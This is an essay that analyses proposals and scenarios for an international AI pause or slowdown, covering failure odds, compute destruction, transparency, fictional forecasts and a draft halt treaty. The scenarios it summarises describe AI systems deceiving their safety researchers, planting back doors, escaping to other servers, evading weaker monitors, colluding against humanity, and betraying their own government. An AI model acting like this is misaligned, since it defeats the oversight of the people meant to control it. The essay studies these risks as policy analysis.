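In his most detailed example, researchers have made real progress on alignment after several years of the deal, and a new American president is enthusiastic about AI. Some American companies announce that they can see a safe path to superintelligence and start letting their systems improve themselves. China, Russia and the Europeans are not convinced by the safety case, but they aren't sure it is wrong. The deal's success weakens it here, because progress on alignment gives an impatient government a respectable reason to leave. A deal signed in 2029 would also have to survive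 the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 in its first ten years.

If the deal faces the same risk of failing every year, p, its chance of surviving ten years is (1 − p)^10. Setting that equal to the estimated 0.5 gives a p of about 0.067, or 6.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving twenty years is 25%, and the chance of surviving thirty is 12.5%.

The risk would probably change over time. Agreements may be most fragile when they are new, before officials on both sides have learned to work together. In that case, a deal that lasted ten years would have a better than even chance of lasting another ten. But AI becomes more valuable throughout the scenario, so a country would gain more by breaking out of the deal. If this effect is larger, 25% is too optimistic.

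Each extra year of a pause adds some risk, so one of the authors objects to judging a slowdown by its length. He would rather have five years in which safety researchers get a lot done with help from capable AI systems than ten years with less capable systems that teach them little about the ones they will eventually face. He thinks a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run could do more harm than good by using up political will and the lead over other developers. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog described the plan similarly, as America using up its lead to gain several years of alignment research while knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave.

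The same author considers breakdown a bigger danger overall than covert projects because it is more likely (50% versus 20%). He expects the world to fare slightly better after a breakdown than after a covert project wins, by a factor of about 1.3, but this doesn't offset the difference in likelihood.

### Why the race would resume faster

Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres during the slowdown. The authors call the extra compute "dry tinder" because it could allow a much faster AI race if the deal failed.

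In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading developer is one year away from superintelligence in 2029 when the deal stops it. By 2033 the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute. If the deal collapsed then, the developer might need only a month to get there, even without counting anything it had learned in the meantime. People would have a month instead of a year to notice and correct problems. A single company might also reach superintelligence before any government understood what was happening.

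The deal lets companies build data centres partly because algorithms, the other main source of AI progress, are harder to control. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and a covert project can copy it, whereas a data centre stays in one place, where soldiers can guard or destroy it. Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI design cause more alignment problems than bigger versions of familiar ones.

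The other reason is that safety may take much more compute. Most current models work through a problem in written steps that people can read, called a chain of thought. Future models might reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that would be more efficient but that people couldn't follow. If the readable method needed ten times as much compute, companies with plenty of spare chips could keep using it. With a fixed supply of chips, using it would slow them down tenfold.

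The researcher Tom Davidson would do it the other way round, banning new data centres and letting algorithms improve. A breakdown would then be less explosive, because companies would first have to build the extra data centres, which takes a long time. The drawbacks are that covert projects would have more to copy and less compute would be left for safety. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. The authors rate breakdown as the bigger danger, so their estimates give the proposal some support.

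### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses the dry tinder problem by making sure that the new compute doesn't outlast the deal. Each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing, and each expects retaliation if it does. Plan A calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

Kokotajlo recommends two methods and would use both. In the technical one, chip makers build new chips that work only while they keep receiving codes from the rival country. Beijing could shut down the new American chips by withholding its codes, and Washington could do the same to China's, without either using military force. But engineers might find a way around the shutoff, or a chip maker might leave a hidden way in, and each government would worry that the other had done so.

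The cruder method is harder to cheat. Each country builds its new data centres next to the other, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could seize the other's sites. The staff would expect this and destroy their own chips before leaving, to keep the other country from getting them. Kokotajlo contrasts this with data centres in northern Virginia, which China could destroy only by firing missiles at the outskirts of Washington.

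This only works if the sites are close to the rival. If they were further away, the authors expect that the two powers would be more likely to fight over them, that one side might capture its data centres and hold them, or that neither would destroy them because the cost was too high. When the sites are next door to the enemy, the owner can't defend them, so it has a strong reason to destroy them itself.

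Afterwards, both countries would fall back on an agreed reserve of older compute, called "cold storage", sized to roughly reflect the balance of power before the deal. That would restore the old balance in chips but not in knowledge. Companies would have spent years publishing their research, so more of them would be able to join the new race, and they would start it with better algorithms.

It is doubtful that leaders would ever use this power. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, raised another of Davidson's points with him, that a country breaking the AI deal can hope its rival does nothing, because the rival would lose its own data centres in the exchange, and with them much of its economy. The victim of a nuclear attack, by contrast, can be expected to fire back because it has little left to lose.

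Kokotajlo wants governments to lose a lot if they destroy compute. If they stood to lose little, they would threaten to do it over tariffs. If they stood to lose enough, they would do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's intelligence explosion, and would settle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomacy. Rodriguez asked whether the losses might be so great that no government would accept them even then, in which case the explosion would go ahead using all the new compute. Kokotajlo agreed that this worries him. In his example of the enthusiastic new president, the other governments might be too afraid to act and just hope for the best.

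He still thinks that outcome would be better than today's course, because the world would have had several extra years to prepare, and if the other governments chose not to act, they must have judged the danger to be fairly small. But leaders might also hold back because they would lose most of their economy, and they might accept a large risk to avoid that. By the mid-2030s of the scenario, AI does most of the work and funds the citizens' dividend. Each year the new compute becomes more dangerous, but destroying it would also do more economic damage, so the threat to destroy it becomes less credible.

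The authors suggest stocking the reserve with large numbers of special chips that can run only the one safe model built into their hardware. If those chips could keep hospitals, factories and offices running, leaders might have less to fear from carrying out the threat.

Seizure could also go wrong. The staff might fail to destroy the chips in time, or their government might order them to wait while it negotiated, and the rival would then capture a large stock of advanced compute. Chinese troops entering Mongolia would be invading a third country, even if no one died. Kokotajlo accepts that a breakdown could still lead to a world war, and claims only that the arrangement makes one less likely. He also expects long arguments about who gets to destroy what. Canada and Mongolia would host the data centres and could destroy them, which would give them power over both the United States and China.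 He thinks that might attract them to the plan, but the deal's survival would then depend on two more governments.

### What openness gives away

Total research transparency makes open cheating much harder and secret cheating somewhat easier. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works for the AI evaluation group METR, outsiders could read a company's research and run any experiment its own researchers can run.

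The blog's author had just finished a long study of the risks at leading AI companies and describes how much harder the work is without this access. METR had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR were allowed to discuss them. A friend compared it to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

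Kokotajlo has similar doubts about monthly inspections. A company could wait for the inspectors to leave and then break the rules, or it could pass off dangerous training as harmless alignment research, a deception only an expert would recognise. If companies posted their research logs in real time, rival firms and foreign governments would read them too, and competitors have both the skill to spot a violation and a motive to report it.

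Openness also lets Plan A work without a global regulator. If the research were secret, the two governments would probably need a joint body with access to everything, and both would have to trust it.

Total transparency also lets covert projects read the research. One Plan A author compares it with two more secretive arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", a select group of auditors and researchers would see everything but live and work cut off from outside communication for long periods, sending out only redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", they would be cut off almost completely and could send out little more than an occasional yes or no.

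| Arrangement | What the outside world sees | Safety-relevant information that gets out | AI progress that covert projects can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all training code and algorithms | 90% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from isolated auditors | 40% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | An occasional yes-or-no signal | 0% | 7% |

The last column is a share of all progress in AI capabilities, and its arithmetic is simple. The author assumes that half of this progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A thief who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the compute that trained it. Under total transparency, 67% of the progress in algorithms and data leaks, along with 10% of the weights, and half of 67% plus half of 10% is about 38%. (The author's own table labels the 67% as the share defended, but the totals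 only work if it is the share that leaks.)

On these guesses, filtered transparency, the middle option, looks like a poor trade-off. Moving to it from total transparency cuts the leak by about a third but loses more than half of the useful safety information. Algorithmic security cuts the leak to 7%, but leaves the public and most of the government with almost no idea of what is going on. A small leak might matter more than these percentages suggest if a covert project needs only one missing idea, though even a project that knew everything would still be short of chips.

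Openness has other drawbacks. If every company can copy a rival's safety methods, none has much commercial reason to pay for developing them, so the authors would have governments subsidise alignment research or grant temporary patents on safety techniques. Companies would also lose trade secrets worth enormous sums, and might sue. Planned Obsolescence expects the world to end up with a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors, and would push for assessors who work inside the companies. Even that would be a big change from questionnaires, but the two governments would depend on what a small number of people see and are free to report.

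### When the alarm works and nobody acts

Kokotajlo's "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous.

He gives the example of a Chinese company that finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. The systems quickly become much more capable, and some existing alignment techniques stop working. Because the research is public, the news spreads around the world at once. American officials want the work stopped, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The United States can complain, impose tariffs or refuse to invite China to the next Olympics, but it probably won't destroy every new data centre over a risk that experts dispute. If the Chinese regulators are wrong, the deal can fail even though the research is public and nobody has broken the agreement.

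Plan A is supposed to make such mistakes less likely by giving regulators more time and information, and by having rival companies argue that an AI is dangerous while its developer argues that it is safe. Kokotajlo thinks this is about as much as anyone can do while still intending to build superintelligence. He thinks people who find the remaining risk unacceptable should support shutting down AI development.

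According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The contributor who gave the 20% estimate for covert projects sounds more hopeful. He gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% if they spend ten years under a crude compute cap that makes no exception for safety research, and 20% if there is no slowdown. The 95% applies only if the deal lasts the decade and people run it well, so it is consistent with Kokotajlo's 15%. The authors estimate that about half of such deals would not get through the decade intact.

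One critic of the plan argues that it has many ways to produce evidence but nothing to make people act on it. Someone has to decide whether missing chips are a bookkeeping error or the first sign of a covert project. The critic points out that in the plan's own list of ways it could fail, the monitoring usually works. The deal fails when regulators defer to the companies, when officials approve safety cases because they want to succeed, or when a leader persuades himself that it is time to go ahead and dares the others to stop him. The threat of losing compute can deter deliberate cheating, but it can't stop people from misreading evidence in the way that suits them.

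The critic proposes a code of conduct that would commit leaders and officials to telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing harm. A president who explains away an intelligence report probably wouldn't respect such a code. The public scrutiny Kokotajlo describes is a stronger safeguard, at least for research in declared data centres, where thousands of outsiders can read the same logs and object publicly.

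Evidence of a covert project would probably come from spies and satellites, and a government would keep much of it secret to protect its sources. A few officials would weigh it in private. They would know that calling it cheating might force them to end the deal and destroy the data centres their economy ran on, so they would have strong reasons to believe an innocent explanation.

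## Stories in which a pause comes another way or never comes

Plan A relies on an American president who acts on warnings. In other scenarios, governments negotiate after an AI system escapes, a company stops development on its own, or China threatens war. In some of these, the talks fail or the pause gradually breaks down. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments make no deal until both have superintelligence.

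### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The Chinese leader then nationalises AI research and starts gathering the country's best researchers and chips around DeepCent.

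By January 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-2, can triple the speed of the company's work on algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain does not release it to the public. The only people who know everything it can do are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and Chinese spies. When OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government in February, officials are most interested in how well it hacks. Chinese agents steal it soon afterwards.

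Nobody negotiates a pause, largely because the public never learns of the finding that might have frightened it, and the officials who do hear about Agent-2 mostly see a weapon. America is ahead, but China has just found a way to catch up through theft, which convinces Washington that it is in an arms race.

The two endings split in October 2027. OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Safety researchers find signs that it is deceiving them, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive, and DeepCent is only a couple of months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. In the other, it restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down, and the company goes back to weaker systems whose reasoning people can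 read. The American government makes up for some of the lost time by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors. So even the hopeful ending begins with a slowdown inside one American project, while China keeps going.

In AI 2027, the United States and China reach a deal only after both have superintelligence, and in both endings their AI systems do much of the bargaining. In the race ending, both countries' systems are misaligned. They agree to design a joint successor that suits them, and their governments accept it as a guarantee of peace, but the successor later wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the American system is aligned and the Chinese one isn't, so the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government in return for resources in space.

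Neither deal is a pause in the sense used here, because superintelligence already exists and nobody is trying to delay it. In a pause, human negotiators would agree to limits that their own inspectors could check, but these leaders depend on their AI systems to work out the terms and to tell them whether the other side can be trusted. That is safe only if alignment has already succeeded. A deal this late can prevent a war, but it can't give researchers more time to work on alignment.

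The dates in AI 2027 now look early. In the story, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, while Kokotajlo's current median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The original forecast allowed for this progression to be up to about five times slower or faster, so a delay of about a year is well within its range. The delay is also little evidence for or against the political half of the story, which depends on secrecy, a theft and one committee's decision.

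### An escaped system as a warning shot

In many writers' scenarios, a warning shot prompts governments to act. A very short example appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that ends with three one-paragraph "hypothetical futures".

The first story is set in the late 2020s, after the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a national project. An AI system breaks out, copies itself to many rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. The international community deletes every copy and concludes that worse is coming. Both governments would prefer to stop AI development altogether, but each fears that the other would race ahead, so they agree to restrict the size of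 new training runs by an unspecified amount and to verify that both comply.

The system in the incident must be capable enough to spread and kill, yet weak enough for people to find every last copy. The scenario also depends on leaders drawing the right lesson. Scher and Thiergart write that the international community "correctly identifies" the problem, but officials could just as easily blame one company's poor security, suspect the rival country, or take comfort from having stopped the system. Scher and Thiergart wrote these scenarios to show when verification would be useful, and they call them plausible but not necessarily their main predictions.

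Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tell a longer version with a less dramatic outcome in *Advanced AI* (2025). It contains five scenarios with two endings each. In the one called Diplomacy, the company FrontierAI releases an AI agent, Nova, in September 2027. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve the company's security, Nova had hidden several back doors in the company's systems. After the release, a user presses Nova to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its back doors, copies itself to servers in countries with lax enforcement, and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before the company and the American military's cyber command shut it down.

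Nobody dies, but people wonder what the next system might do. The American president asks companies to pause new deployments until the situation is clearer. In early 2028 governments meet in Washington, pool money for alignment research and announce a new institute in London. They also propose a monitoring agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but the plans stay vague. By the middle of the year both countries are working on more capable systems again.

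The warning shot puts AI on the diplomatic agenda and brings in a good deal of research funding, but it interrupts development only briefly, and no agreement keeps it stopped. That seems more believable than an immediate treaty. No pause agreement has followed the real attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 either.

Other shocks in the same set of stories do even less to bring about a pause. In the Take-off scenario, terrorists use a freely downloadable model to help make a virus, which they release at an international airport in 2029. Several travellers fall ill and a few die. Governments crack down on biology laboratories, monitor wastewater and speed up vaccine production, but they don't stop AI development. By then companies that don't use the new systems are falling behind, and anyone can download a version. In another scenario, a wave of cyberattacks leads the United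 States, the European Union and China to ban the open publication of models trained above 10^26 FLOP. Companies can still build such models if they keep them closed.

Nova differs from these cases because it belongs to one company, which can switch it off, and because it escapes before the economy depends on systems like it. A warning shot a year or two later may be more frightening but achieve less.

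### An agreement that lasts and one that decays

In Diplomacy, the two governments reach an agreement only after a second push. In February 2029 EthosAI, the most cautious American developer, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, but one success could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. EthosAI asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability, including models that companies use only internally.

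The president and his Chinese counterpart talk over a hotline set up after the Nova incident. Neither will stop research at home, because each fears being dominated by the other. They settle for stopping their companies from publicly releasing more capable models, banning open models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, and tightening data centre security. They choose these limits partly because each side can check them, since a public release is much harder to hide than a training run in a guarded building.

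But this agreement doesn't stop the race. Companies can keep building stronger systems as long as they don't sell them, and military work continues in secret. Özcan and colleagues describe two ways the story could continue.

In the first story, Licensed Utopia, FrontierAI announces in October 2029 that it can detect with high accuracy whether an AI system is being deceptive. Six months later, researchers have a reliable way to stop systems from scheming against their developers. After a year of international debate, the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Companies need a licence to develop advanced AI and may work only up to a capability limit. The members review the limit every year and can raise it by a supermajority. Companies also have to use standard alignment techniques, accept audits and on-site inspections, and pay a 25% AI tax that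 the members share. The IAEA expands to enforce the rules.

The treaty survives its first test in 2032, when a country outside it tries to steal model weights and investigators discover that two researchers were blackmailed into giving away important ideas. The members suspend new licences for a while and tighten security.

In the second sequel, Unstable Pause, the same release ban makes matters worse. Companies switch to designs that no longer reason in readable text, so existing methods for inspecting them stop working. Because nobody may release the newest models, academics and foreign safety institutes have to test their ideas on older ones that may not be clever enough to deceive anyone. The US government won't share the models with outside scientists for fear of revealing military capabilities, and the Chinese government has similar worries. In July 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive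 tells a new US president that wide deployment would bring enormous growth and keep America ahead of China. The president approves a twelve-month "controlled pilot" in secure government facilities. China does the same within days, and generals on both sides treat the pilots as a sprint.

Both sequels start from the same agreement, governments and hotline. They differ in whether researchers learn to tell when an AI is lying. In the good ending, researchers solve most of the technical problem first, and the treaty then spreads the solution and shares out the benefits. The treaty does much less to buy time, which is the main reason anyone wants a pause. Events follow the same order in Scher and Thiergart's third future, where a company solves alignment in the 2030s and its superhuman AI then helps set up a worldwide monitoring system.

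The way the scenarios were built makes them even weaker evidence about what would lead to a treaty. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which give 512 possible combinations, then discarded the implausible or less useful ones and grouped the rest. One question was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, adopt a binding agreement to restrict AI models above some threshold. Of the ten endings, only Licensed Utopia clearly has such an agreement. The team started with the treaty as a given and then wrote a history that could lead to it. *The future of AI*, the Centre's web version, presents the scenarios as starting points for planning, and the team decided not to say how likely each one is.

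### A pause refused, then accepted under threat

The Arms Race scenario has nearly the same technology as Diplomacy but different politics. The Centre assumes that the largest training runs initially grow 3.25-fold a year in both, and that AI takes over research at the same pace in both until 2027. In Diplomacy, researchers from several countries begin working on verification in 2026, a year before Nova escapes. In Arms Race, the United States starts a secret national project with the three leading companies, China finds out and builds its own, and nobody can reliably check what anyone else is doing.

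China steals American models in 2027 but falls behind again. In February 2028 an American cyberattack sets its project back by a month. Chinese leaders begin to fear that superhuman AI could let the United States shoot down or disable their nuclear missiles. In July 2028 the Chinese president proposes on television that both countries pause military AI development, and links the offer to what China does about Taiwan. Britain and India try to mediate. The United States refuses, arguing that an agreement would be meaningless without reliable verification.

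In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later, and the war spreads to data centres in both countries. In the other, called Multipolar World, Chinese ships surround Taiwan. The American president gives them 72 hours to leave, and the Chinese president answers that he won't rule out using nuclear weapons unless America stops its secret AI work. America then agrees to pause some of its military AI programmes, impose no new export restrictions on AI hardware and not attack Chinese infrastructure. In return, China must pause some of its own military AI programmes, lift tariffs and guarantee supplies of critical minerals.

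Verification has not improved since Washington turned down the earlier offer, but the two sides sign anyway. The European Union and several neutral countries set up inspections afterwards, using auditors in data centres and chip factories, satellite images and tamper-evident cameras. In this story, poor verification makes a truce look worse than racing only until racing could lead to nuclear war.

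The inspectors soon struggle to tell permitted services from forbidden training, because by this time companies can improve a model with work that looks just like ordinary customer use. So governments end up restricting commercial AI as well, and markets crash. Each side keeps accusing the other of cheating, but neither wants to escalate over evidence it can't confirm. The inspectors gain a little more power with each crisis. The story leaves open whether the truce lasts the two more years needed to replace existing chips with tamper-proof ones.

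In Scher and Thiergart's second future, the agreement also results from a threat. An American company, working with the government, develops an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if American development continues. The two countries sign a mostly one-way agreement under which China checks that American development is going slowly. China needs hardly any monitoring because it has so little compute. It might also get access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

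A threat like this explains why the leading country would stop, which is hard to explain in gentler stories. But the threat works only if the United States believes it, and an American president might decide that China is bluffing, or that a few more months of secret work would make the threat harmless. Özcan and colleagues openly acknowledge how close this route comes to catastrophe, since the same refused offer leads to war in one ending and a truce in the other.

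### A company stops first

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (Ruby, 2026) describes a pause that starts with a company. The story, published on LessWrong on 1 April 2026, is written as a news report with invented quotations from real people. In it, Anthropic announces that it will stop training new models but keep selling its existing ones, and gives no date for resuming training. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members own no shares in the company, both approve the decision.

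The official explanation, one sentence long, is that safety techniques are not yet adequate. According to rumours from anonymous sources, the newest model follows the company's principles only on the surface and can talk its way past the weaker AI systems meant to monitor it.

Within two days AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value, and Anthropic may have lost $150–250 billion. People listen because a company would hardly throw away that much for publicity. A bill to stop construction of new data centres gains eight sponsors in Congress. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea call for emergency negotiations on a binding agreement. China's foreign ministry expresses deep concern and asks for more cooperation through the United Nations. OpenAI praises Anthropic's conscience and offers jobs to its staff. No other company stops, and the story ends before any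 government signs anything.

One reader of *Anthropic's Pause* called it wish-fulfilment. The reader argued that the real Anthropic has always said drastic action would need compelling evidence, so if it ever paused, something specific would have scared it, and it would have to show other experts what that was. In the reader's view, if journalists have to ask why the company stopped, that is a sign that the announcement has failed. The reader compared the fictional pause with the OpenAI board's removal of the company's chief executive in 2023, when the board gave only a vague statement about his candour and failed to keep him out. A second reader thought the pause would simply look irrational, and found it bizarre that five governments would rush to support it.

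The author largely accepted this. The story was meant to show how the world might react to a pause, in answer to people who say that a company stopping alone would achieve nothing. The author admitted that the joint statement came too quickly and that so many favourable reactions were unlikely to happen together. The author also thought that even a serious push for worldwide legislation would have a less than 50% chance of producing adequate laws.

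The objection seems right to me as a matter of logic, so to speak, but the cost of the pause does count for something.

A loss of that size shows that Anthropic's leaders believe the danger is real, but governments and rival companies would still want to know whether those leaders are right before stopping too.

The second reader also sketched a pause scenario that they might find convincing. Anthropic discovers that its best model is close to being able to cause a catastrophe by itself, has dangerous goals, and can evade monitoring. The company has a two-month lead over its rivals and is losing perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, so it first tries every fix it can think of. None of them clearly works, and it learns through back channels that other companies are seeing similar problems. It asks Britain's AI institute and METR to review its evidence, shows the results to its competitors,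 and only then goes to Congress and the United Nations with a draft policy. In this version, the company persuades others with its evidence and the news that its rivals have the same problem.

The back channels are a weak point because companies have good reasons to keep such problems to themselves. A third reader suggested a private system in which chief executives could signal that they were willing to discuss a pause, and which would connect them only if at least two had done so. That would help with the fear of speaking first. The companies would still have to agree on terms, and those outside the arrangement could keep developing frontier AI.

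The second reader expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse because the company would be unable to pay for compute. The author thought that research on existing models would cost much less than training new ones, but guessed that the company's products might stay competitive for only 6 to 12 months.

The real Anthropic has been more cautious. Futurism reported that in June 2026 the company wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to the LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, Anthropic also argued that it couldn't pause alone while less careful developers continued, and many people considered this lip service. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) likened the statement to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and pointed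 out that humans were still around three years after that letter.

### The steps between alarm and agreement

| Story | What starts it | Who decides | What they agree | How they check it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Rivalry between two superintelligences | Mostly the AI systems | A jointly designed successor | Leaders trust their AI systems | Human extinction |
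| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A leaked memo, then rivalry with China | A US committee, later the AI systems | A late peace deal | Leaders rely on AI systems | The American side keeps control |
| Scher and Thiergart, first future | An escaped AI kills hundreds | Both governments | Limits on training runs | Mutual verification | More time for safety work |
| Scher and Thiergart, second future | A Chinese threat of war | Both governments | Slower American development | China monitors the United States | Left open |
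| Licensed Utopia | Nova, then EthosAI's warning | Dozens of governments | Licences and a rising capability limit | Audits and inspections | Faster growth, concentrated power |
| Unstable Pause | The same | The two presidents | A ban on releasing stronger models | Releases are visible | Both sides loosen the ban in 2031 |
| Multipolar World | A nuclear standoff | The two presidents | A pause in some military AI | Outside auditors, added later | A fragile truce |
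| *Anthropic's Pause* | A company's private safety findings | The company | Nothing yet | No agreement to check | Calls for negotiations |

Hardly any of these stories shows people bargaining, although the two sides would have to settle who keeps the lead, whose data centres to inspect first and what happens to military projects. Özcan and colleagues cover the talks that lead to the licensing treaty in a single sentence about a year of debate. In *AI 2027*, AIs handle the difficult part. Scher and Thiergart go straight from fear to agreement, and Ruby's story ends while governments are still issuing statements. The Multipolar World truce comes closest to showing the bargaining, because it lists what each side gives up.

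The stories are also less independent than they look. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among the 20 experts who commented on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s compute projections to set upper limits for its own. Scher helped write both the three short futures and the draft treaty for a halt. When several of these writers imagine an escaped AI, a stolen model or a last-minute deal between Washington and Beijing, they may be drawing on the same conversations.

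## A draft treaty for a full halt, and the case for a managed slowdown

The most detailed draft treaty for a halt comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that moved from technical alignment research towards policy in 2023. They disagree with Plan A mainly over whether people can safely use more capable AI systems to solve the alignment problem.

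### Four trajectories

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published six months before the draft, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four courses that governments might take as AI advances, and they accept only one.

In Barnett and Scher's plan, Off Switch and Halt, governments first build an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technology they would need to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Building it doesn't commit anyone to using it. Later, if leaders are willing, governments use it to impose a halt that could last decades. For now, Barnett and Scher ask only for the off switch, because they see too little political will for a halt. They think people who don't worry about alignment should want the off switch too, since it would also help against terrorists and rogue states.

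In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to shut down every rival project. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have described versions of this plan. It works only if the United States keeps its lead, prevents theft, avoids a war, controls an intelligence explosion and turns its technical advantage into lasting control. Barnett and Scher think the resulting superintelligence is extremely unlikely to be aligned.

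In the Light-Touch scenario, companies are in charge and face little regulation, much as they do now. According to the paper, other countries would probably steal the best models, and governments would probably get involved once AI mattered to their armed forces. Under Threat of Sabotage, rivals slow each other down by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. This lasts only while they can monitor each other's projects and damage them in time.

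| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that a harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they are too favorable to the halt because they are based on a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but the risk of losing control would not be low if half the world ignored the halt. The low rating for war is also hard to reconcile with the later draft, which allows military strikes on countries that cheat.

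None of the four is a managed slowdown like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out 14 months later. The comparison therefore gives reasons to prefer a halt over a race, but not over a deal that lets capability rise slowly.

### What the draft would forbid

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council would adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately change a limit for up to thirty days. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that the rules can change quickly, though other powerful states might get seats.

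The rules for a training run depend on its size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must open their code and data to review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs are illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments can't recall the many that are free to download, but they can try to stop anyone from making them much better.

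Scher and colleagues propose a low limit on training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They would prefer to limit those abilities directly.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

The draft treaty would require governments to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared data centre or monitor it in place. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Smaller clusters would not need to be registered, so the treaty's effectiveness depends partly on how much someone could do with 16 H100-equivalents.

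An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the draft's standard precision, and twice as many at a lower precision that developers can also use for training. Scher and colleagues assume the lower precision, but they also assume the chips do useful work only half the time, so the two adjustments cancel out. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 useful operations a second and would take about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

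A cluster of 16 chips would need two years to finish a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP, which is long enough to discourage most people. But it would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on improving existing models, in 73 days, so that limit is easier to break in secret. Ten such clusters working together could also finish the 10^24 FLOP run in 73 days. To address this, the draft treaty counts linked chips as a single cluster, which the owners would have to register.

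The deadlines are less consistent. One article gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while an appendix allows up to two years for those between 16 and 100 chips. A cluster of just under 100 chips needs about four months for a forbidden run, so it could complete several if it stayed hidden for the full two years. Inspectors would reach the large sites much sooner, starting on the first day with those above 10,000 chips, and most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that a staged search gives states more chances to hide chips.

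### Why the draft restricts research

Better algorithms would make all of these numbers outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, a run that would have taken 16 chips two years would take them about 81 days. After several more years, ordinary home computers might be enough, and governments would have to choose between monitoring those and abandoning the halt.

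Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would have. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on ways of spreading training over many small sites. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

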